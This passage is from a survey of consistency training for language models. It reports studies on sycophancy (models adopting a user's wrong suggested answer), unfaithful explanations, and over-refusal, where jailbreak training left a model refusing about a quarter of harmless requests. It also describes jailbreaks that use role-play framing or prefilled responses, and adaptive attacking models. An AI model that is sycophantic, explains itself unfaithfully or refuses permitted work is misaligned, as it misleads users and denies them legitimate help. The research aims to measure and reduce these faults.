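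If the seed comes from a trusted source, the developer fixes it as true, and step 4 discards whatever conflicts with it. The method can also run without a trusted source, on seeds that the model writes itself. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version without step 4 works under two conditions. The seeds behind a given question must be correct with at least some probability p\*, and giving the model a correct related fact must multiply its chance of answering that question correctly by at least 1/p\* on average. If 80% of seeds are correct, a correct seed has to raise the chance by a quarter, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, which makes up for the wrong seeds even if those never lead to a right answer. Without a trusted source, the method therefore still relies on the model being mostly right about the seeds, and on some topics it won't be.

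On CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things, the assumption seems to have held. Llama-2-7B judged 71.7% of claims correctly when prompted with a few examples, and 83.5% after training on unlabelled seeds it had written itself. Without step 4, accuracy was 77.5%, so choosing a consistent set of truth values contributed about half of the gain. Starting from 20 labelled claims instead gave 80.6%, compared with 77.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same claims. Combining labelled and self-written seeds gave 84.9%.

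Akyürek and colleagues also measured agreement and accuracy together, on 250 pairs of similar claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". Training cut the share of pairs in which the model called both claims true from 34.4% to 19.2%, and raised the share in which it judged both correctly from 36.8% to 49.6%. A variant that trained only on contradictions cut the first share further, to 12.0%, but raised the second less, to 47.6%. On balance, only about half of the contradictions that this variant removed became correct pairs, and the rest became other errors, such as calling both claims false.

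Deductive closure training made models much better at answering questions that depend on newly learned facts, though their accuracy started low. The counterfactual part of the MQUAKE benchmark inserts false "facts" into a model and asks questions that depend on them. With ten inserted facts, models answered 0.7% of questions correctly after fine-tuning on the facts alone and 41.7% after the best version of deductive closure training. With a thousand facts, the figures were 4.1% and 15.4%. In another test, models that had learned the name of a celebrity's mother had to name the child when given the mother. Accuracy in this reversed direction rose from 2.2% to 48.3%, while accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%.

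"Accuracy" on MQUAKE means agreement with an untrue claim. Akyürek and colleagues warn that people could use the method to make misinformation more coherent.

Newer and larger models still struggle with logical relations. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, was consistent on 86% of propositional-logic items but only 50% of items with nested negation ("it is not the case that X is not Y"). *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* reports that consistency on transitivity (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C) fell as models got larger, much as it did on simple implication. Both papers test models but do not train them, and the first does not establish whether consistency training could close the gap without reducing accuracy.

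### The same question in other words

Paraphrases are the simplest kind of related question, and much of the work on them puts the agreement into the training data instead of the loss. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024) first fine-tune a model on reworded versions of each instruction. They then train it to distinguish between similar responses that differ in quality, using rewards from the model itself. In *RoParQ* (2025), each training example contains a question and a paraphrase of it, along with instructions to restate the question, paraphrase it and verify that the model would choose the same option again.

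*Hallucination-R1* (2026) uses no consistency term either. It fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on the correct answers to paraphrases chosen for their difficulty. Its strictest measure counts a question as solved only if the model answers every retained paraphrase correctly, so a model gets no credit for repeating one wrong answer. When labels are available, training on them in this way seems a sensible way to get agreement without rewarding it separately.

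*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* rewards agreement directly, in systems that look up documents before answering. The model writes several answers to each paraphrase of a question, and each answer's reward is its average similarity to the answers given to the other paraphrases. With five paraphrases and six answers each, this would take 720 comparisons per question, so the training compares each answer with only a random sample of the answers to other paraphrases. Where correct answers exist, a second reward measures overlap with them.

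Some of the inconsistency in these systems arises because the search returns different documents for different phrasings of a question. Llama-3.1-8B's answers to paraphrased trivia questions scored 77.8 for consistency when the system searched separately for each paraphrase, and 88.5 when it used the same documents for all of them. Although training the model can't make the search more stable, it can make the answers depend less on which documents the search returns.

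Training improved consistency, and accuracy held steady or rose. On short questions, training also rewarded correct answers, so the accuracy gains there are only weak evidence of the consistency term's effect. The runs on long, open-ended questions are more informative because they had no such reward, but accuracy is harder to define for those questions.

### The same question in other languages

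The same problem is worse for translated questions, because a model is often much more accurate in one language than in another. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) gives the best account of which answers spread between languages. Its experiments cover 26 languages and nine models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

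Their objective, penalised consistency optimisation, has two parts. For a question in English, training minimises

KL(new model ‖ original model) − β × the average of log P(translated answer | translated question)

where the average runs over the new model's answers and P is the original model's probability in the other language. The reward favours English answers that the original model would also have given in, say, Swahili. A matching formula with its own β covers questions in Swahili. Both targets come from the frozen original model, so they don't move during training.

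The KL penalty does more here than limit drift. Without it, each language would simply adopt the other's most likely answer, and two languages that disagreed would trade places and still disagree. With it, the best solution is a product:

new probability in English ∝ original probability in English × (original probability in Swahili)^β

If β is 1 for both languages, both end up with the same product and therefore agree. Liu and colleagues' practical version, direct consistency optimisation, fits the model to this product by supervised training on parallel questions and candidate answers. It has the same solution but doesn't require sampling new answers at each step.

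Multiplying the two languages' probabilities favours the more confident language, whether or not it is right. Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 in English and 0.4 in Swahili. The products are 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for the correct option and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the wrong one. Rescaled to sum to 1, these put the correct option at 86% in both languages. But if the model gives the correct option 0.6 in English and 0.1 in Swahili, the same calculation puts it at 14% in both, so the model now favours the wrong option in English too.

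The model was usually more confident when it was right, at least in the better-resourced languages. Liu and colleagues found that the entropy of Qwen2.5-14B's answers, which is higher when the model is less certain, averaged 0.41 on questions it got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong. Joint training on 12 languages raised the model's agreement score on a general-knowledge test from 68.6 to 79.2. The score compares how the model ranks the candidate answers in each pair of languages. Without using any labels, the training also raised accuracy by 4.0 points in English and by an average of 9.6 points in the other languages. A rival method, which trains on the majority answer across languages, raised agreement by only 4.2 points and left English accuracy unchanged.

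Swahili and Yoruba were not in that experiment because most of the models were close to guessing in those languages. When Liu and colleagues paired each with English separately, the outcome depended on the weights. Giving one language a small β and the other a large β keeps the model's answers in the first language close to its original ones, so that language serves as the reference.

| Pair | Reference side | Agreement before and after | English accuracy (points) | Other language's accuracy (points) |
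|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Swahili | neither | 49.4 → 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| English and Swahili | Swahili | 49.4 → 59.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 |
| English and Swahili | English | 49.4 → 56.6 | slightly up | +4.2 |
| English and Yoruba | neither | 45.7 → 57.2 | −15.9 | −1.2 |
| English and Yoruba | Yoruba | 45.7 → 55.4 | −20.0 | −1.2 |
| English and Yoruba | English | 45.7 → 51.7 | +3.0 | +1.4 |

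Agreement rose in every row. In both language pairs it rose least when English was the reference side, which was the only setting that didn't lower English accuracy. A developer who chose the weights by the agreement score would have picked a setting that lowered English accuracy by 12 points with Swahili, or 16 with Yoruba. In the two-option example, β values of 0.1 for English and 10 for Swahili would leave the correct option at 55% in English and raise it to 87% in Swahili, even though the model began confidently wrong in Swahili.

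Liu and colleagues recommend anchoring on whichever language the model handles best, rather than always on English, and checking the weights against a small validation set. This check needs some labelled questions, so the method is label-free only when the developer already knows which language to trust. Liu and colleagues also caution that some differences between languages are legitimate, because the correct answer can depend on the culture where the question is asked.

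### Turns of one conversation

A model can also contradict what it said, or silently assumed, earlier in the same conversation. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a guessing game. The model secretly picks one of ten numbers and answers yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the experimenters copy the conversation and ask in the copy which number the model picked, so the question doesn't affect the real game.

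GPT-4o's chosen number changed in 43% of turns, although the answers it gave never contradicted each other. The conversation doesn't record the choice, so the model may be working out a plausible number afresh each time someone asks. Including the chosen number in the context removed the instability.

Luo and colleagues also tried to train for stability, using conversations without open contradictions. Their loss adds a KL term to cross-entropy, the pointwise loss used in ordinary fine-tuning. The KL term compares the model's probabilities for the ten numbers at each turn with those at the first probe, which serve as the reference. They tested each part separately on Qwen-2.5-14B.

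| Training | Turns in which the number changed | Games with an open contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100% |
| Cross-entropy only | 32% | 14% |
| KL term only | 14% | 100% |
| Both | 14% | 95% |

(The paper defines the last measure as the share of games without a contradiction, but it marks lower values as better and describes decreases as improvements, so the figures are evidently contradiction rates.)

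Each term fixed a different fault. The KL term compares only the answers to the hidden probe and does not directly train the yes-or-no answers, which probably explains why the open contradictions remained. The combination kept nearly all the benefit of the KL term but almost none of the benefit of cross-entropy, although Luo and colleagues call it a compromise. The percentages are consistent with a test of 21 games. If so, 95% is only one game better than 100%. Weighting the two terms differently might work better.

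The study didn't measure factual accuracy, and the game has little of it to measure because no secret number is more correct than another. A model could also satisfy the KL term by keeping its first secret number while giving answers that contradict it, and the contradictions in the table suggest something like this happened.

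## Making answers ignore irrelevant cues

Sycophancy is a simpler target for a consistency term than negation or translation, because the two prompts differ only in a hint about what the user believes and should get the same answer. The reference answer is also easy to choose, because one of the prompts has no hint. Developers hold the model's answer to that prompt fixed and train the model to give the same answer when the hint is added.

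*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that applies to all the methods below. The clean prompt asks how inflation affects saving and offers four options, of which the correct one is D, that inflation discourages saving. The cued prompt is identical except that "THE ANSWER IS C" appears between the question and the options. If a model answers D to the first prompt and C to the second, the cue has changed its answer.

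### Fine-tuning on the clean answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, proposed the most direct remedy, known as BCT. For the inflation question it works as follows:

1. Give the model the clean prompt and store its whole response, including any reasoning. Here the response argues that inflation erodes the value of savings and ends in D.
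2. Add the cue to the prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model to write the stored response when it sees the cued prompt.

The loss for one question is

−log π_θ(y | x_cued), with y sampled from π_θ₀(· | x_clean)

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives response y to prompt x, θ₀ is the parameters before training, and x_clean and x_cued are the two versions of the prompt. This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and it is a consistency term only because y is the model's own response to x_clean before training. If the model answered A to the clean prompt, BCT trains it to answer A to the cued one.

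Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions that the same model had answered. The cue was a user's suggestion of a randomly chosen answer, so it was sometimes right. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested. They also trained a control model on clean prompts with clean answers to measure how much of any improvement came from extra training alone.

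They measured how much more often a model chose a particular wrong option when the prompt pointed to it than when it did not. The training used only the first cue in this table.

| Cue | Untrained | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Earlier example has a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
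| Order of two texts to compare | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The transfer to other cues is the most encouraging result, although the control accounts for about a third of it. BCT helped little when the prompt contained a wrong argument, perhaps because the model copies the argument's faulty steps instead of settling on an answer. It didn't help when the cue was the order of two texts. That cue has no clean prompt, since the texts have to come in some order.

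The training also did not make answers more consistent across paraphrases. Chua and colleagues asked each question in ten wordings and measured how much the answers varied. The spread was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as for the control. Although the model learned to disregard several kinds of hint, this result is evidence against the hope that training for one kind of consistency will improve the others.

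Accuracy on clean prompts fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, but the control fell to 61.1%, so the consistency term was probably not responsible. Accuracy fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes. Fine-tuning on the clean response also teaches the model not to mention the cue. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that the model then mentions the cue less often even when the cue still changes its answer.

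### Matching internal activations

A model processes a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer of the network, every token has a long list of numbers called its residual-stream activation, which later layers read and add to. Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced at Google DeepMind, compares these numbers instead of the written answers. It is the activation method that Africa and Mani later tested. The loss is

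average over ℓ and t of ‖h_θ,ℓ,t(x_cued) − sg(h_θ₀,ℓ,t(x_clean))‖²

where h_θ,ℓ,t(x) is the activation at layer ℓ and token position t when a model with parameters θ reads prompt x. The double bars measure the length of the difference between two activations. The symbol sg stops the gradient, and θ₀ again stands for the original parameters, so the clean activations are a fixed target. Option D appears in this loss only as part of the prompt. Training never uses the model's answer.

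The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. In the inflation example, these are the options and the formatting instruction that follow "THE ANSWER IS C". The loss therefore trains the model to process the options as if only the question had come before them. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match activations at all positions, training became unstable. Restricting the loss to the shared ending fixed this but makes the method depend on where the cue is. If the cue came last, the prompts might share only the markers that close the user's turn, leaving very few activations to compare.

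Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations could work. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on cued prompts and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompts. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Overwriting only one layer gave 65%, so the loss covers every layer.

### Results for BCT and ACT

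The two methods performed about equally well on sycophancy. The table gives the share of questions on which each model avoided a wrong answer the user suggested.

| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

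Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, had the least room to improve. ACT improved its resistance to sycophancy by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 90.3% to 87.8%. BCT improved resistance more and lowered the MMLU score less, to 89.1%.

Irpan and colleagues also applied both methods to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals by wrapping a harmful request in a framing such as role-play. The clean prompt is the bare request, and the wrapping is the cue. They trained only on requests that the model refused when bare and answered when wrapped, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they also tested DPO, with the clean response as the better answer and the cued response as the worse, and fine-tuning on responses from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

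| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Untrained | BCT | ACT | DPO | Older model's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% | 3.5% | 11.2% |
| Attacks that succeed, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% | 8.1% | 13.9% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% | 83.7% | 82.6% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% | 63.8% | 87.5% |

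BCT stopped nearly all the attacks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. Both tests of needless refusal consist of requests that look harmful but aren't, so the rate in everyday use would be much lower. The tests are also small, with 86 and 105 requests, and the XSTest differences are within the margin of error. Even so, one would expect some increase in needless refusals, because every training example ended in a refusal, which encourages the blanket caution described earlier. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers would fix this, but they didn't test it. Training with BCT and ACT together performed about as well as BCT alone.

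In a blog post about the work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues recommend BCT mainly because it simplifies training. Developers often fine-tune on a stored set of approved responses, which can go stale. The developer's policy may change, so that the old responses teach the wrong behaviour, or the responses may come from a weaker model. BCT avoids both problems by generating new targets with the model it is about to train.

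The evidence that training on a weaker model's responses does harm is mixed. Fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash on sycophancy targets from GPT-3.5-Turbo cut its MMLU score from 90.3% to 66.4% and made it more sycophantic. But in the jailbreak experiment, where the targets came from a model only one generation older, they led to fewer needless refusals on WildJailbreak than BCT did. Old targets are clearly harmful when the gap in ability is large. For smaller gaps, the better argument for fresh targets is that they follow changes in policy automatically.

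### Scoring the model's own cued answers

BCT always trains on stored text. At every token of the inflation response, the model is given the beginning of a sound argument for D and learns to continue it. In use, it has to continue its own text, which may already contain the start of an argument for C. Han and colleagues argue that models trained on stored responses memorise the wording of the training data, and so generalise poorly and lose other abilities. Results from Chua and colleagues also suggest that wording matters. When they trained with one phrasing of the user's suggestion instead of 64, the effect of untrained cues fell by 20% instead of 37%.

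On-policy consistency training (OPCT), the method that Han and colleagues propose, trains on responses that the model writes to the cued prompt. It uses two copies of the model. The student reads the cued prompt, writes a response and learns from it. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model that reads the clean prompt. It writes nothing, and only supplies the probability it would have given to each token of the student's response. The score for token t is

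δ_t = log π_θ(y_t | y_<t, x_cued) − log π_T(y_t | y_<t, x_clean)

where π_θ is the student, π_T is the teacher, y_t is the token and y_<t is everything the student wrote before it. A positive δ_t means that the student found the token more likely than the teacher did, and training makes such tokens less likely. Averaged over the student's responses, the sum of these scores is the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, so minimising it brings the student's behaviour on cued prompts toward the teacher's on clean ones.

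Suppose that, for its final letter, the student gives C a probability of 0.6 and D a probability of 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.02 and 0.9. Writing C then scores log(0.6/0.02) = 3.4, a large penalty, while writing D scores log(0.3/0.9) = −1.1, so training makes D more likely. This example is simplified, because the teacher's probabilities also depend on the student's earlier reasoning. If that reasoning already supports C, the teacher may give C a high probability too. Much of the correction then has to come from penalising the earlier tokens where the reasoning went wrong, which BCT cannot do because its stored response never contains them.

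Han and colleagues compared OPCT with fine-tuning on clean answers on three models that reason before answering. The sycophancy rate is the share of cued questions on which the model gives the wrong answer the user suggested.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuning on clean answers | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5% | 12.9% | 8.6% |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8% | 12.0% | 8.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% | 8.7% | 6.7% |
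| Average | 15.4% | 11.2% | 8.1% |

These rates understate the improvement, because a model sometimes picks the suggested option by mistake even without the cue, about 5.7% of the time on clean prompts. The cue therefore accounted for 9.7 percentage points of the untrained model's rate, 5.5 after fine-tuning and 2.4 after OPCT. OPCT removed about three quarters of the cue's effect, and fine-tuning removed a little over two fifths. On the inflation question, Qwen3-8B still argued for C after fine-tuning on clean answers but chose D after OPCT.

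The jailbreak tests give some support to the claim about memorised wording. Against a fixed set of attacks on new requests, BCT and OPCT were about equally strong, with at most 4% of attacks succeeding. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, so that the attacks could adapt. In their results section, they report success rates near 0% against OPCT, 5% on average against BCT and 97% against undefended models. The appendix figures for individual models are worse for BCT overall, at 16.9% for Qwen3-4B, 12.0% for Qwen3-8B and zero for gpt-oss-20b. By either set of figures, OPCT was more robust on the two Qwen models.

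BCT's perfect defence of gpt-oss-20b is less impressive because the training ruined the model. Its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 90.6% to 6.8%, whereas OPCT kept it at 88.4%. But OPCT did not always protect a model's abilities, even though its paper's title refers to minimal degradation. Qwen3-8B's score on the same test fell sharply after OPCT, from 80.8% to 59.2%, which is barely better than the 57.4% it scored after BCT.

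The jailbreak comparison may also be unfair to BCT. Han and colleagues trained it for five to nine passes over the data, where Irpan and colleagues used one, and with a higher learning rate than OPCT on every model, so overtraining could explain some of the damage. The sycophancy runs are a better comparison because both methods made a single pass. In those runs, fine-tuning on clean answers lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores by 15 to 35 points on three tests of general ability, while OPCT's scores stayed within about 7 points of the untrained model's. OPCT is slower, however, because the student has to write new responses throughout training. Its three sycophancy runs took about 48 hours in total, compared with 2.5 hours for six fine-tuning runs.

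### What the clean prompt has to provide

BCT, ACT and OPCT all assume that the model already behaves well on the clean prompt. They have no other information about what a good answer is, so they can strengthen bad behaviour if the model already shows it on the clean prompt. For sycophancy the requirement is fairly weak. The clean answer needn't be correct, as long as the user's opinion hasn't influenced it. Training then leaves the model about as accurate as it was. For jailbreaks the model has to refuse the bare request. Irpan and colleagues removed the examples where it didn't, because training on them could make the model consistently unsafe.

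The better prompt can also be the longer one. Han and colleagues used OPCT to train models to give safety warnings without being asked, such as that whole cherry tomatoes are dangerous for toddlers. The teacher's prompt included the relevant fact and the student's didn't, so the student learned to recall the fact without being given it. On warnings from subject areas outside the training data, OPCT did better than fine-tuning for two of three models and equally well for the third. The method can therefore teach a model to use knowledge it has but tends not to mention. It works only if some prompt brings out the right behaviour in the teacher.

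### Which part of the network to match

ACT matches the residual stream, but a loss could also compare a transformer layer's attention heads, which let each token draw information from earlier tokens, or its MLP, a block that then processes each token separately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for each and compares both with BCT and ACT.

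Attention consistency training (AttCT) minimises the average of JSD(A_clean ‖ A_cued), where A is one attention head's weights on earlier tokens and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric, bounded variant of KL divergence. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) minimises the average of 1 − cos(h_clean, h_cued), where h is the activation inside the MLP and cos is 1 when two activations point in the same direction. As in ACT, both methods average over the tokens that the clean and cued prompts share.

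The table shows results averaged over five models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The middle columns give the share of the cue's original effect that remained after training, measured on two sets of questions.

| Method | Effect left, held-out bias test | Effect left, MMLU | ClearHarm attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| BCT | 78% | 95% | 36% |
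| ACT | 4% | 3% | not tested |
| MLPCT | 19% | 10% | 37% |
| AttCT | 1.9% | 8.5% | 27% |

(The paper prints a jailbreak figure for ACT but also states that the test was not run, so the table omits it.)

BCT did far worse here than in Irpan and colleagues' experiments, even on the same models. They found that it cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 76% to 11% for Gemma 3 27B, while Gautam and colleagues found no improvement. This is most likely because Gautam and colleagues trained small add-on adapters, whereas Irpan and colleagues updated the attention weights and searched for a good learning rate for each method. The table is therefore weak evidence that BCT is a poor method, though it suggests that BCT's results depend on how the training is done.

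The internal methods' near-perfect scores did not carry over to a different sycophancy test, in which 50% would mean no sycophancy. The untrained models agreed with users 90% of the time, and the trained ones still did so 78–84% of the time, whatever the method. On Qwen3-4B, AttCT raised the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 6% to 27%, an increase that its average on jailbreaks does not show.

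Matching activations works only if the cue changes them at tokens that both prompts share. Some attacks supply the first words of the model's response so that it continues in a compliant tone. Later tokens can't affect the activations of earlier ones, so the shared prompt tokens have identical activations in both versions, and the loss is zero before training starts. BCT avoids this problem. It reduced the extra compliance these attacks caused from 52 points to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and from 36 to zero in Gemma-3-27B.

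BCT was also the only method that helped when the unwanted behaviour built up over a conversation. After a user had rejected its answers 20 times in a row, Gemma-3-27B showed strong signs of distress in 62% of conversations on open-ended tasks. BCT reduced this to zero, while the three internal methods raised it to 85–90%. Gautam and colleagues conclude that internal matching suits a short cue wrapped around a question, and output training suits behaviour that extends over a whole response or conversation. They also found that ACT, MLPCT and AttCT change the residual stream in nearly the same direction, while BCT changes it in a different one. Choosing among the three internal methods may therefore matter less than choosing between any of them and BCT.

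### Correct cues and cues in new places

All the sycophancy tests above use cues that point to a wrong answer, so a model that always ignores the user gets a perfect score. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested what happens when the user is right. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and the reinforcement-learning method of Imran and colleagues, using the same 1,213 questions for each.

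All four methods reduced the influence of wrong suggestions, but their ranking differed from the one Gautam and colleagues found. On Gemma, BCT removed at least three quarters of the effect, and ACT and AttCT removed about half. On Llama, BCT removed the least. Because the rankings vary this much, there is little basis for calling one method the best against sycophancy.

Gupta and colleagues then took questions that the models got wrong without a cue and added one that pointed either to the correct answer or to another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of cue more than half the time. After training they followed both far less, and the correct cues lost about as much influence as the wrong ones. This follows from the losses, which are all lowest when the cue has no effect. The BCT target was the model's own answer without the cue, so it often contradicted correct cues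 in training, including 144 of the 239 in Gemma's training data. Gupta and colleagues also tried BCT targets that took account of whether the cue was correct, but these mostly weakened the training without making it more selective.

Whether this is a fault depends on the cue. A model can reasonably ignore "I believe the answer is B" on an exam question, because the statement contains no argument. But users often know things that the model doesn't, and a model that has learned to discount their opinions may discount that knowledge too. The drop that Chua and colleagues saw on tasks about repeating a user's mistakes is consistent with this.

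The effect also depended on where the cue appeared. In training it always came before the question, and when Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of its influence. Differences in cue strength do not fully explain this, because among cues that the original Llama followed about equally often, ACT removed 82% of the effect when the cue came before the options and only 17% when it came after them. Chua and colleagues had varied the cue's position in their training data, which seems a sensible precaution.

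The protection is only partial, partly because training weakened the signal from familiar cues but left in place the route from cue to answer. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads that carry a cue's influence to the answer. After training, resetting those heads to the values they take when the prompt contains no cue corrected 60–91% of the errors that cues still caused, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

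## Making explanations match behaviour

Training a model to ignore cues changes its answers but doesn't make its explanations of those answers more accurate. Researchers have tried training models to give explanations that support the chosen answer over its opposite, depend on the same words in the prompt as the answer does, and fit the model's answers to related questions. A newer method, Self-CTRL, has the model state a general rule about its behaviour and compares that rule with what the model does.

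### Support for the answer over its opposite

GPT-4 can explain why a hotel review is genuine and also why the same review is fake, and in one case it gave essentially the same reason both times, that the review used a lot of positive language. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, argue that such an explanation can't be faithful, because it gives no reason to choose one answer over the other. They score explanations by their weight of evidence:

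score = log [P(answer | question, explanation) / P(opposite | question, explanation)] − log [P(answer | question) / P(opposite | question)]

The score is positive if the explanation raises the probability the model gives to its answer. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability that a review is genuine, or odds of 9 to 1. An explanation that raises this to 98%, or 49 to 1, scores log(49/9) = 1.7. One that lowers it to 80%, or 4 to 1, scores log(4/9) = −0.8, even though the model's answer is still "genuine". Zhao and Daumé call an explanation consistent if it scores above 2, which means it multiplies the odds by more than seven, and inconsistent if it scores below 0.

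They tested three open models they had fine-tuned to spot fake reviews. The share of inconsistent explanations was 61.7% for Yi-1.5, 75.4% for Llama-2 and 85.6% for Mistral. These figures may overstate the problem, because the models had learned to classify reviews without an explanation in the prompt, and adding almost any text might make them less confident. The wording of the prompt also affects the scores. Scores for the same explanations under different formats had rank correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.6.

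To improve the scores, Zhao and Daumé sampled 80 explanations for each review and used DPO to make the highest-scoring ones more likely than the lowest-scoring ones. They treated the model's answer as the reference and trained the explanation to match it. Average scores rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points. They also report this as a 43.1% to 292.3% improvement, but percentages mean little for a score that can start below zero. Mistral's average on hotel reviews stayed negative because even its best sampled explanations averaged −2.1, and this kind of preference training can only promote explanations that the model already produces.

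A higher score could reflect only surface agreement, so Zhao and Daumé also tested whether the explanations helped a second model, the "student", predict the original model's answers. They trained the student on 10 or 20 of those answers, with or without explanations, and then had it predict the original model's answers to new reviews. The table gives the student's F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100.

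| Model and reviews | Answers only | With explanations before DPO | With explanations after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, hotels | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama-2, hotels | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Yi-1.5, hotels | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, products | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Llama-2, products | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Yi-1.5, products | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

The students improved in every case, but this does not by itself show that the explanations were faithful. The original models scored 93–94 on the task itself, so predicting their answers was nearly the same as spotting fake reviews. An explanation that described real signs of a fake review would help the student whether or not the original model had used those signs.

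### Attention to the same words

A more direct approach is to measure which words in the prompt influenced the answer and which influenced the explanation. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, did this mainly with a method called LIME, which blanks out different sets of words 500 times and estimates how much each word affects the probability of the output. They rank the words by importance for the answer and again for the explanation, then compare the rankings using Spearman correlation:

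ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of words and dᵢ is the difference between word i's two ranks. The correlation is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If a prompt has three words and the top two swap places between the rankings, the correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

Models scored far below that. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the average correlation for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.18. The correlation varied widely between explanations of the same answer, averaging 0.05 for the worst of five samples and 0.32 for the best. Admoni and colleagues used these differences for DPO, with the best explanation as preferred and the worst as rejected.

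| Llama-3.1-8B on ECQA | Average correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.182 | 70.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the best explanations | 0.107 | 71.5% |
| DPO on best and worst explanations | 0.206 | 69.7% |

Fine-tuning on the best explanations made explanations match behaviour less well, which is surprising because filtering and fine-tuning had worked well for the answers and verdicts in Li and colleagues' experiments. DPO helped, but only a little in absolute terms. Most of its gain remained when the trained model explained the untrained model's answers, where the correlation was 0.202, so the model may mainly have learned a better style of explanation rather than more about itself. On Qwen2.5-7B, the worst explanations improved only from 0.108 to 0.109, and the median fell slightly.

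A bigger problem is that a word's importance depends on how it is measured. Admoni and colleagues repeated the work with integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each word as the input changes from a blank baseline to the real text. Training on one measure did not reliably improve the other. Given the same five explanations, the two measures ranked the same one highest only about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. They conclude that the methods capture different kinds of importance. That may be right, but it means a developer can't treat a higher score on one of them as a general gain in faithfulness. The same caution applies to *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, which proposes turning existing faithfulness metrics into rewards for reinforcement learning.

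Admoni and colleagues also compared the scores of correct and incorrect answers. Across four sets of questions and two models, the average correlations differed by at most 0.011, and neither group consistently scored higher. A model can therefore rely on the same words for a mistake and for its explanation of that mistake, so the score does not indicate whether an answer is correct. There is also no reason to expect that training to raise the score will improve accuracy, which changed by no more than about one percentage point in these experiments. A better match could help explain why the model was wrong, provided that the measure of importance is sound.

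### Answers to related questions

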